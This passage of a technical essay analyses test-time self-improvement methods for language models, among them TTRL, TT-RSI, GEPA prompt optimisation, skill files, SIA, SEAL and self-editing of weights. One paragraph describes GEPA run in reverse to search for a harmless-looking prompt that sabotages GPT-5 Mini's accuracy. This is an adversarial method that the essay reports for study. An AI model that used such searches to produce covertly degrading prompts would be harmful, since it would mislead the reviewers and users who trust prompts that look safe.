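A wrong vote over a frozen model's answers affects only that result, but TTRL makes the wrong answer the training target. In the earlier example, 45 per cent of the answers shared one tempting error and 40 per cent were right. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and shrinks all the others in proportion. After three rounds, the error accounts for 73 per cent of the answers and the right answer for 19 per cent, so a single answer is less likely to be right than before training.

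Zuo and colleagues offer a partial reply, which they call the "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right label only 37 per cent of the time, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. When the label is wrong, most of the other wrong answers still differ from it, so they correctly receive no reward.

Reward accuracy can be high even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose 10 of 64 answers agree on a wrong result, 6 are right, and the other 48 are all different and wrong. Those 48 correctly get a reward of zero, so reward accuracy is 75 per cent. But GRPO gives each of the ten matching wrong answers an advantage of 2.32 and every other answer −0.43, including the six right ones. Training on this question therefore strengthens only the wrong answer. The model can still recover if progress on other questions changes the vote in time.

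Drawing more answers doesn't help, because a larger vote only makes the model's favourite answer win more reliably. For a question with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability ρ, Wang and colleagues show that the chance of a vote over m answers missing the favourite is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

Their own method updates more cautiously when the vote is divided, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It does not address cases where a confident majority is wrong, which they concede the model cannot generally detect without outside help.

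Other papers have tried to fix the label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses checks with outside tools to break it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards all the information in the minority answers, some of which are right.

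### TT-RSI: learning from revisions instead of votes

Wu and colleagues, who supplied the stick problem, propose dropping the vote. Their method, TT-RSI (test-time recursive self-improvement), appeared as a preprint in November 2026. It combines a refinement chain, which doesn't change the weights, with training that moves the benefit of refinement into the weights. Wu and colleagues measured each part separately on the same Qwen3 models.

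The chain is the same eleven-attempt loop that solved the stick problem. To see which features of the prompt mattered, Wu and colleagues varied what the four-billion-weight model saw before each attempt. The figures are averages over two 2026 competitions, AIME and HMMT. The fix and break rates apply to a single revision, and the last column shows where accuracy would settle if those rates stayed constant.

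| In the context before each revision | Final accuracy | Fix rate f | Break rate b | f/(f + b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full previous solution, neutrally presented | 63.6% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 65.4% |
| The same, with an instruction to check and correct it | 60.4% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.0% |
| Previous final answer only | 59.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 60.6% |
| Solution to a different question | 50.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 49.6% |

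First attempts averaged 53.8 per cent, so revision without an outside check helped in three of the four versions. Huang and colleagues had found only losses, though with much older models and prompts that asked the model to find faults. Explicitly asking for corrections was worse here too, lowering the fix rate proportionally more than the break rate.

Wu and colleagues point out that final accuracy is within two points of f/(f + b) in every version. This is weaker support for the fix and break model than it seems. With fix and break rates as low as 3.8 and 2.0 per cent, ten revisions should cover less than half the distance to that limit and bring accuracy to about 59 per cent, but it reached 63.6. The rates were estimated in a separate batch, and averaging two tests makes them less precise, but accuracy evidently rose faster than constant rates this low allow.

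By its fifth attempt, the chain also scored higher than a vote over ten independent answers, while using 68.6 per cent fewer tokens. Five attempts therefore used about as many tokens as three independent ones, which suggests that the model reasons less once it has a solution to look at. Gu and colleagues saw the same shortening, but in their experiments independent answers did better. Here, unlike in their experiments, the model sees only one earlier solution at each attempt, which may leave more room for a fresh approach. With the same number of tokens, the chain led voting by 2.1 points, or between one and two of the 63 questions.

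### Moving a revision into the weights

The training half uses self-distillation. For a question q, the current model writes a solution a₁ and a revision a₂. A frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ₀, acts as the teacher and has one of these solutions in its context. The student is the model in training. It writes a short solution of its own, of at most 1,024 tokens, and at each token of that text the software compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to the next one. The gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. There are three losses, with D for the distance between the two distributions:

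L_ans = D(π_θ₀(· | q, a₁) ‖ π_θ(· | q))

L_ref = D(π_θ₀(· | q, a₂) ‖ π_θ(· | q, a₁))

L_acc = D_ω(π_θ₀(· | q, a₂) ‖ π_θ(· | q))

L_ans trains the student to answer from the question alone as the teacher would when given a first attempt (a₁). L_ref trains the student to revise, using the first attempt, as the teacher would when given the better second one (a₂). L_acc trains the student's first attempt directly on what the teacher gains from the second. The subscript ω marks a token weighting between 0.5 and 1.5, highest where swapping a₁ for a₂ changes the teacher's prediction most. The total loss is the plain sum of the three.

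No step in this procedure checks whether a₁ or a₂ is right. The method relies on revisions being better than first attempts on average, so the model learns their mistakes as well as their corrections. It still has more to learn from than a vote, which uses only final answers. In a geometry problem from Wu and colleagues, six of eleven independent answers were 73 degrees and three were the correct 74. In the refinement chain, the tenth attempt corrected the coordinates and calculated 74 but still reported 73, and the eleventh reported 74. A reward based on the final answer would treat the tenth attempt as another vote for 73, while a teacher that reads the attempt can pass on the corrected coordinates.

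Each of the three losses improved accuracy on AIME 2026. The four-billion-weight model's first attempts were right 65.0 per cent of the time before this training, 68.6 per cent after training with L_ans alone, 69.4 with L_ref alone, 71.4 with both, and 72.5 with all three. It also helped that the model in training kept writing new solutions for the teacher to read. When the solutions came from the original model throughout, first attempts still reached 70.8 per cent, but a chain of eleven attempts ended at 74.4 per cent instead of 83.3.

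### Later attempts compressed into the first

Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of this training, without L_acc. Write μ for the original model's distribution over first attempts and T for the effect of one revision, so that its k-th attempt has the distribution μTᵏ⁻¹. Suppose each update makes the student match the teacher exactly. Then an update adds one original revision to the first attempt and one to the revision step itself. After n updates, the first attempt has the distribution μTⁿ, and a single revision has the effect of Tⁿ⁺¹. The k-th attempt of the trained model is therefore

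μTⁿ(Tⁿ⁺¹)ᵏ⁻¹ = μT^((n+1)k − 1)

which is attempt number (n + 1)k of the original model. After ten updates, the first attempt would be as good as the original's eleventh, and the second as good as its twenty-second. L_acc speeds this up further.

If every update were exact, a model's first attempt after 100 updates would be at least as far along as the original model's 101st. Real training falls well short of this, because one gradient step closes only a small part of the gap between student and teacher. After 100 updates, the model with four billion weights scored 61.9 per cent on its first attempt, below the 64.3 per cent that the original reached on its eleventh. The eight-billion model also fell short. Only the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, scored higher after training than its original version did through a chain of attempts, by 42.0 per cent to 39.7.

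The theorem also implies that exact training brings the model to the end of its original refinement chain sooner but doesn't change where the chain ends. If the fix rate f and break rate b are constant, accuracy still settles at f/(f + b), and training improves the first attempt only if revision already raised accuracy. The measured results need not match this, since the actual training departs from the theory in other ways. In theory, training with L_ref alone leaves first attempts unchanged, but on AIME it raised their accuracy by 4.4 points, presumably because answering and revising use the same weights.

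### What each half adds

The main test covered five competitions: AIME and HMMT from 2025 and 2026, and BRUMO from 2025. Wu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each competition's questions and averaged the scores.

| | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, one attempt | 34.84% | 55.76% | 60.10% |
| Refinement only, eleven attempts | 39.73% | 64.33% | 66.31% |
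| Training only, one attempt | 41.99% | 61.90% | 64.17% |
| Both | 50.48% | 69.64% | 72.24% |
| Training on votes (TTPO), then a vote | 44.67% | 65.76% | 67.58% |

For the four-billion-parameter model, refinement alone added 8.6 points, training alone added 6.1, and both together added 13.9, almost the sum of the separate gains. For the other sizes, both together added more than that sum. Training evidently doesn't use up the benefit of refinement, at least over 100 updates, although the theory predicts that it eventually would.

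TTPO, in the last row, was the strongest vote-based alternative to TT-RSI and generated as many tokens per question. TT-RSI leads it by six to nine of the 153 questions, depending on model size, and chance could account for a good part of that lead. Wu and colleagues describe the final scores as averages over twelve runs, but all fifteen scores behind the "both" row correspond to whole numbers of questions, which twelve-run averages would almost never do. The scores probably come from one chain per question, in which case a single lucky answer adds more than three percentage points on a competition with 30 questions.

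A simpler baseline does almost as well. On AIME 2026, a vote over 64 answers from the untrained four-billion-parameter model got 24 of the 30 questions right, while TT-RSI got 25. The vote needed almost six times as many attempts but no training.

### Questions with a wrong majority, and other tests

The original model's majority vote was wrong on the remaining six AIME questions, so learning from revisions should have the advantage there. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from each model, or 384 per model. The original model got 22 right. Training on revisions raised this to 49 and made the majority answer correct on two of the six questions. After TTRL, the number was 19, and the majority answer was still wrong on all six. The drop from 22 to 19 is too small to show that TTRL entrenches errors, but the number fell to 9 and 8 with two other methods that train on answers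 agreeing with the majority.

After training on revisions, the model's majority vote was still right on 24 of the 30 questions. If it got two questions right that the original vote had missed, it must also have got two wrong that the original vote had right, a loss Wu and colleagues do not discuss. The average accuracy of single answers did rise, from 66.6 to 71.4 per cent.

Some of what the model learns carries over to other tests. After training on AIME 2026, the four-billion-parameter model's average on three other competitions rose from 48.6 to 51.0 per cent. After training on HMMT 2026, the gain on other competitions was about three points. Training on AIME 2026's own questions raised the score on that test by 7.5 points, compared with 3.3 points from training on HMMT. Across all six pairings, training on a different competition gave between a quarter and two thirds of the gain from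 training on the test's own questions. The rest of the gain was specific to the questions used. TTRL did not transfer in these experiments and lost a fraction of a point on average, though Zuo and colleagues had reported clear gains on other tests with an older model.

### The bill for 30 questions

One update on the AIME 2026 questions took 8.53 minutes on four H20 graphics processors. At that rate, a hundred updates take just over 14 hours, which is about 57 GPU-hours for 30 questions, or nearly two per question. The model generates about 95 million tokens during these updates, or 3.2 million per question. A chain of eleven attempts can use at most about 430,000 tokens per question, given the limit on each attempt. The updates raised the accuracy of the model's first attempts from 65.0 to 72.5 per cent, or about two more questions out of 30.

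This is fast for a method of this kind. In the same comparison, TTRL took 22 minutes per update and TTPO took 46. Training still makes little sense for a user who has 30 questions and wants the answers today. It is reasonable only if the operator keeps the weights and they improve answers to many later questions. The LoRA file from TT-RSI can be reused in this way, but Wu and colleagues tested its transfer only within competition mathematics and did not report whether the model got worse at anything else.

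Their evidence comes from one preprint and one family of models, with at most eight billion weights. The listed settings include only one random seed, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments, whether training on majority votes helped or harmed could depend on the seed alone. The training used each AIME question about 107 times, and the whole test was available from the start. Real users' questions arrive one at a time and seldom come from the same competition.

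## Lessons stored as text: GEPA, skill files and the comparison with training

An operator can keep a lesson without changing the model's weights by having the harness save it as text and add it to the context of later requests. The improvement then outlasts the conversation and reaches everyone who uses the system. The text may be a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), a skill file that explains how to do one kind of task, or an agent's memory, which holds notes from earlier tasks. People can write these texts by hand, or a model can write them from a record of its own failures.

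### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, improves prompts by trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) apply it to systems that make one or more model calls, each with its own prompt. One of their systems answers questions that need facts from several documents. It searches once, summarises the results, and searches again. The only instruction in the original prompt for the second search was to produce a query from the question and the summary.

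GEPA needs training questions and a way to grade the answers. It sets some of the questions aside for comparing prompts and repeats four steps with the rest:

1. Run: the software picks a prompt from its pool and tries it on a few questions, recording the reasoning, the tool calls and their results.
2. Reflect: a model reads this record along with the prompt, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and works out which instructions led to the failures.
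3. Rewrite: the model writes a new version of the prompt.
4. Test: the software tries the new prompt on the same few questions. If the score rises, the prompt joins the pool, and the software scores it on all the questions set aside.

When the budget of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the questions set aside. According to the new prompt in the search example, the first search often covers only one part of the question, and the second should look for the missing part. For instance, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

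Reinforcement learning would have reduced each failed search to a low reward. GEPA's model can read why the search failed, so a few failures may be enough to suggest a general rule. Agrawal and colleagues expect learning through text to take fewer attempts than training mainly for this reason.

The choice of prompt to rewrite next also matters. A search that always continues from the best prompt tends to get stuck on one strategy. GEPA therefore keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one question, unless another prompt does at least as well on every question and better on some. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three questions, B solves only the third, and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C, because A solves the same question and one more. It keeps B despite its low average, because only B solves the third question. It then picks A with probability two thirds and B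 with probability one third, since A leads on two questions and B on one. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always continuing from the best prompt.

### Text against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1, on a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task.

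| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating work without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
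| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, and GRPO gained 3.7. GEPA's biggest gains were on tasks that involve searching documents, probably because a few sentences of strategy can redirect the whole search. GRPO beat GEPA on AIME by six points, or about two of the 30 questions, perhaps because a competition problem already states what the solver has to do.

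The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The complete run took 3,593, and GRPO used between six and seven times as many. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts, not to learn from failures.

The GRPO runs were also short. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million graded attempts, more than 200 times as many as these runs used. The table therefore compares the two methods on small budgets and does not show how well either would do with a larger one. The small-budget comparison is the relevant one for many operators, who have few graded examples and often cannot train the model they use.

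### When rewriting the prompt fails

Later papers found that GEPA's results depend heavily on the budget and the training questions. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a limit of 250 calls returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5 per cent did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

GEPA can also overfit. *MAGE* (2026) gave it 30 training questions, and the resulting prompts scored 34.0 per cent on new questions, compared with 62.4 per cent for the starting prompt. With so few questions, a cluster of similar failures pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. A fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0 per cent. Both papers propose rivals to GEPA, so their tests may have been chosen to expose its weak points, but unfavourable settings alone would not easily explain an unchanged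 prompt and a 28-point loss.

Even a real gain may have little to do with reasoning. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 by 5.6 points, to 90.8 per cent, after rewriting the prompt twice. The new prompt told the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to put the letter of a multiple-choice answer in a box, which turned near-misses into answers that the grader accepted. The model also took 30 per cent less time per answer. These instructions are useful to someone who needs that format, but the model had not become better at mathematics. Huang and colleagues similarly objected that a clearer first prompt might have achieved the same thing as Self-Refine. In this test, however, a prompt improved by hand gained only 2.0 points, which could be chance.

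Operators can also improve both the prompts and the weights. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, 2025) combines GRPO with automatic prompt optimisation and reports an average gain of 11 per cent over the original model and 5 per cent over prompt optimisation alone. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between prompt optimisation and weight training. GEPA first finds several prompts that suit different questions, and reinforcement learning then trains the model on attempts made with all of them. The paper calls the prompts "fast weights", but they are text, unlike the fast weights of Feng and colleagues, which are numbers inside the model.

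### Skill files by people and by models

A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates or examples. It covers a class of tasks, such as cleaning a certain kind of laboratory data, and an agent can open it when such a task comes up. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills help on 84 tasks, with programs checking the results. Each agent worked without skills, with skills that people had selected and reviewed, and, where the harness allowed, with skills it had written just before starting.

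| Model | No skills | People's skills | Its own skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% |

Skill files written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, a figure that includes two Gemini models not tested in the third condition. Skill files written by the models lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points. In a later version of the benchmark, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, human-written skills raised the pass rate by 16.6 points and model-written skills again lowered it.

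The models wrote their skills before attempting the task and without feedback, so the files could contain only what the models already knew. This helps explain the models' failure. Many of the files were also vague, for instance recommending a software library without explaining how to use it. Skills written by people supplied details an agent could not guess, such as tested settings, the quirks of a data source, or the file format the checker requires. On one task, these skills raised the pass rate from 1.9 to 94.4 per cent. Li and colleagues barred skills from containing solutions to particular tasks, but part of the gain still comes from knowing what the checker requires, as with GEPA's formatting rules.

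The benefit of skills varied by field, from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, and on 16 of the 84 tasks skills lowered performance. Li and colleagues traced the largest losses in the later version to files that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would have used without them, or led it to use a solver it could not debug. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, while longer, comprehensive documentation added 0.7.

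Models can write better skills when software optimises the files instead of accepting the first draft. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. It reached a pass rate of 60.7 per cent on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4 for skills written by people, 45.5 with no skills and 42.9 for skills the model wrote unaided. The comparison may favour the automatic skills, because they contain task-specific knowledge, while SkillsBench required people to write for a whole class of tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion Li and colleagues drew from their first version, that effective skills require human expertise.

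### SIA: first the harness, then the weights

Training might still help after changes to text stop helping. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a harness for another model, gpt-oss-120b, and runs it. Claude then reads the full log and the scores, and rewrites the harness. On all three tasks in the paper, the system repeated this until progress stalled, then switched to reinforcement learning that trained a LoRA file.

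| Task | First harness | Best harness, frozen weights | After weight updates | Earlier best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law: naming the criminal charge, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU code: runtime in microseconds, lower is better | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Biology: cleaning gene-expression data, higher is better | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Weight updates helped on every task. Rewriting the harness achieved little on the GPU task, but the trained model wrote code that ran 12 times faster. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates supply "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil".

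Hebbar and colleagues' own examples suggest otherwise. On the biology task, the trained model's decisive step was two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers of zero or more, since a count of molecules cannot be negative or fractional. The harness stage never produced those lines, but anyone could now paste them into the harness, and the frozen model would benefit. The fast GPU code is likewise a file that runs without the model that wrote it. In both cases, training was a way of searching for a solution that was itself text. The frozen model might have found it too if it had made as many extra attempts, but they do not report that comparison.

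The law result has a more serious problem. The model wrote programs to classify the cases, and its training rewards came from running those programs on the test cases. The harness stage also used scores on the evaluation data. The 70.1 per cent is therefore not a score on unseen cases. It is also weak evidence that the model learned any law, because the model could have raised its accuracy just by writing a better classification program.

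The size of the gains is also uncertain. *SIA-W*, a conference abstract describing the same approach on the same three kinds of task, reports that weight updates added 16 points on law, cut the runtime of GPU code by 19 per cent and improved results in biology by 19 per cent. *SIA* reports 20.1 points, 92 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. The results roughly agree except on the GPU task, where the case for training looks strongest.

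### Does context already change the weights?

One might object that the distinction between text and weights is artificial, because a context changes the model's calculations much as new weights would. For a single layer and a single input, a change in weights can reproduce the context's effect exactly.

Take one matrix W inside the model. Without the context, a token reaches W as a list of numbers a, and the output is Wa. With the context, information from the earlier text shifts the list to a + d, and the output is W(a + d). Now define a change to the matrix:

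ΔW = W d aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Here aᵀa is a single number, the squared length of a, which must not be zero. Applying the change to a gives

ΔW a = W d (aᵀa) / (aᵀa) = W d

and therefore

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d)

The model with different weights and no context (left side) gives the same output as the original model with the context (right side). ΔW has the same form as a LoRA update of rank 1, the smallest possible rank.

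The algebra works for any shift d, including one caused by irrelevant text, so it cannot show that the model has learned something or that ΔW resembles a step of training. ΔW is also calculated specifically for a. On another input b, it adds W d (aᵀb)/(aᵀa), which is generally not what the context would have added.

For example, suppose W leaves every list unchanged, a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the output is (1, 1). The matrix ΔW copies the first number of its input into the second position, so W + ΔW also turns a into (1, 1). If the context shifts another input, b = (0, 1), by the same d, the output with the context is (0, 2). But W + ΔW gives (0, 1), because the first number of b is 0.

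One lasting update would have to imitate the context on many inputs at once:

(W + ΔW)aᵢ ≈ W(aᵢ + dᵢ) for every i

Finding such a ΔW takes examples and computation. Self-distillation, as in TT-RSI, finds one for a whole model. Prompting neither finds ΔW nor writes it into the checkpoint, so once the context is gone, W gives the same output as before.

The equivalence goes further in a simplified design called linear self-attention. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, use it for their theory. If the columns of E represent the tokens in the context, P and K are trained matrices and ρ is a scale, the output for a query q is

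q + P E Eᵀ K q / ρ = (I + P E Eᵀ K / ρ) q

The matrix in brackets depends only on the context, apart from the query's own column in E. The same matrix therefore acts on every query, like a temporary weight update. Ordinary language models rescale their attention separately for each query, so they have no single matrix that does this.

Such a layer can also learn from its context. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work by von Oswald and colleagues, in which trained linear attention fits a regression to examples in the context by gradient descent, with one step per layer. Their own theorem concerns a model that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown rewards. A simple learning rule for this problem needs two totals for each option, its rewards so far and the number of times the model has tried it. Attention can sum over the context, so one layer can calculate both. Yu and colleagues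 prove that a layer trained ideally on records of this rule will reproduce it for any history of choices and rewards, so the model's choices can improve from round to round while its weights stay fixed.

The theorem shows that learning within a context is possible, but not that chatbots learn this way. It covers one simplified layer trained on records of the same rule it later reproduces, while a language model has many layers, each more complicated, and learns from ordinary text. Yu and colleagues also propose a practical method for language models. It puts earlier answers and self-assessed rewards into the context and uses a majority vote to stabilize the rewards. A wrong majority can mislead the model, as in TTRL, but here the effect lasts only as long as the context.

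### What stored text offers, and what it costs

Stored text has practical advantages over trained weights. An operator can read a lesson, correct one sentence of it or delete it, whereas a LoRA file mixes all its lessons in the same numbers. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent can also inspect and edit its own harness, which is convenient but allows it to store bad lessons.

Text can also be reused across models. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for the Qwen model and used them unchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. That model's average score over the six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent, compared with 65.2 for prompts that GEPA had written for it directly. A LoRA file works only with the model whose matrices it modifies, and customers of a closed model may be unable to train it.

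People can read a prompt and still fail to predict its effect. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that stated the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail. The winning prompt mentioned that honey never spoils, that the Nile is very long and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Few reviewers would have rejected it as dangerous, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent. The model ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

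Lessons also take up room in the context of every later request. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for an agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first batch of tasks and to 195 after a second. Much of the text was lessons about particular tasks, and the prompt from the first batch made the agent worse on other tasks.

Shortening the text brings a different risk. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) argues that repeated rewriting can overwrite instructions that earlier tasks still need, so a system can forget even when its weights are frozen. The procedure it describes accepts a new prompt only if it does better on the current tasks and on a separate validation set, but doesn't test it on the earlier tasks. An operator who kept the old prompt can copy the lost lines back, which isn't possible when a model forgets something through training.

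Separate skill files avoid both problems only if the agent opens the right one. The median instruction file in Li and colleagues' collection has about 1,200 tokens, so an agent can easily load one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with a collection of 34,000 skills, which at that size would total about 40 million tokens, far too many to load together. The tests became increasingly realistic. Agents performed best when the researchers told them to load the right skills. Performance dropped when agents had to decide whether to open them, and again when irrelevant skills were placed beside the useful ones. Both drops occurred before agents had to search the full collection. Finding the right file isn't always enough either, since Li and colleagues saw agents acknowledge what a skill said and then carry on without using it.

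## Models that write their own weight changes: SEAL, self-rewriting and Google's sleep phase

An agent can use a lesson stored in its weights without opening a skill file, but somebody has to work out how to put the lesson there. In STaR, TTRL and TT-RSI, people design the training procedure and the model supplies the answers. Other systems give the model more control over how its weights change. It may write the training text, choose the training settings, or even write new values for the weights.

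### SEAL: training on the model's own notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare their system, SEAL, to a student who learns better from rewritten notes than from the textbook. The model reads a passage C and writes a "self-edit" SE, which is text to train on. Ordinary fine-tuning (SFT) then applies it:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights was prompted to list implications of a passage from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The software trained a LoRA file on the passage and the list, then tested the model on questions about the passage without including the passage in the prompt.

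A second, outer loop teaches the model to write more useful self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and tests how well that copy answers the questions. It then fine-tunes the model on the best self-edit for each passage. This is the same filter as in STaR, except that it selects self-edits by how well the model performs after training on them. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, but found the training unstable.

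After two rounds, SEAL tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. It trained the model either on one passage at a time or on all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the original model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
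| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the scores. Restating its content in several ways helped, and reinforcement learning added 7.3 points with single passages but only 2.8 with 200 passages. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1's notes on single passages is about seven questions, which could be due to chance. Some of the benefit may also come from writing more, because asking for longer lists improved the scores, although reinforcement learning still added a similar amount on top.

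The model could already answer these questions with the passage in its context. For one short passage, pasting it in is simpler and more accurate than training. Training makes sense only if the model has to retain the facts when the passage is no longer in its context, or if there are too many passages to fit.

SEAL can also choose training settings. On ARC puzzles, each self-edit specified which flipped, rotated or resized examples to use, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which tokens to train on. After reinforcement learning, 29 of 40 self-edits from a one-billion-weight Llama model led to a right answer, up from 8 of 40. But Zweiger and colleagues had selected the eight test puzzles because the model could solve them with good settings, and the settings that Akyürek and colleagues had worked out by hand solved all eight.

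### What a self-edit costs, and what it erases

Grading each self-edit in SEAL's outer loop requires a small training run. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than checking a mathematics answer. With 50 passages, five self-edits each and three repetitions to reduce noise, one round needs 750 training runs and takes about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is in its context.

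New self-edits also damage what the model learned from earlier ones. When the model learned passages one after another and kept all the changes, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. It did not collapse completely over eight updates, even though SEAL contains nothing designed to prevent forgetting. Still, forgetting is a serious obstacle for a system meant to keep learning, and the main results don't reflect it because they measure each passage's gain before any later passage can interfere.

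### Editing the numbers directly

SEAL leaves the calculation of the new weights to gradient descent. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a much smaller model without training it. The small model tended to repeat itself endlessly while reasoning. Astra traced the fault to one direction in the model's internal calculations and removed that direction from two layers. The post describes models editing their own weights as future work.

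Fan, He and colleagues (2026) took up that idea later the same month in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own tensors, the arrays that store its weights. Its task was to improve at competition mathematics.

In each turn of a session, the model either runs Python code that reads or changes the tensors, answers practice problems with and without its current edit, or reads its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer for each token. It is limited to 200 code runs and 20 runs of the model itself, which take more compute. The software blocks any code that computes gradients or runs an optimiser. The copy that does the reasoning keeps its original weights during the session, so the investigation takes place entirely in the context, and only the finished edit is kept afterwards.

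One of the tools weakens a direction u, a list of numbers of length one, in what a matrix W produces:

W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

The change multiplies the part of the output along u by 1 − α and leaves the rest the same. With u = (1, 0) and α = 0.05, an output of (3, 4) becomes (2.85, 4). In an early session, the model compared its hidden states on 20 answers that finished with those on 20 that ran out of tokens. It then weakened the direction between the two groups by 5 per cent in layer 8. This raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, a gain barely distinguishable from chance.

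Fan and colleagues then added an outside check. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 practice problems hidden from the model. The model could then submit or withdraw the edit. In five of eight sessions, it withdrew its edit or had none to submit. The edits from the other three sessions were given the full test, in which the model answered each of the 490 problems eight times.

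| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Accuracy on unseen problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | None | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | One direction changed in the last layer, with α = 5 | +6.6 | 61.3% |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | 63.8% |

The best edit is simple. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model keeps a running summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token. The time-step bias influences how quickly that summary fades. According to the model's own explanation, raising the bias makes these layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edit from session 2 is more drastic than "weakening" suggests, because α = 5 multiplies the chosen part of the output by −4, reversing its direction and making it four times as large.

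### Where the 6.6 points came from

An answer that reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens counts as wrong, so a model can score higher just by finishing more often. Fan and colleagues report how many answers reached the limit, which is enough to calculate the accuracy of the rest.

| Weights | Right, of all answers | Out of tokens | Right, of finished answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
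| Session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

Accuracy among finished answers stayed at about 86 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from finishing more often. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it hit the limit, while the edited model stopped and gave the right answer. The newly finished answers may belong to harder problems, in which case the steady accuracy would hide a slight improvement in reasoning, but there is no direct evidence of one.

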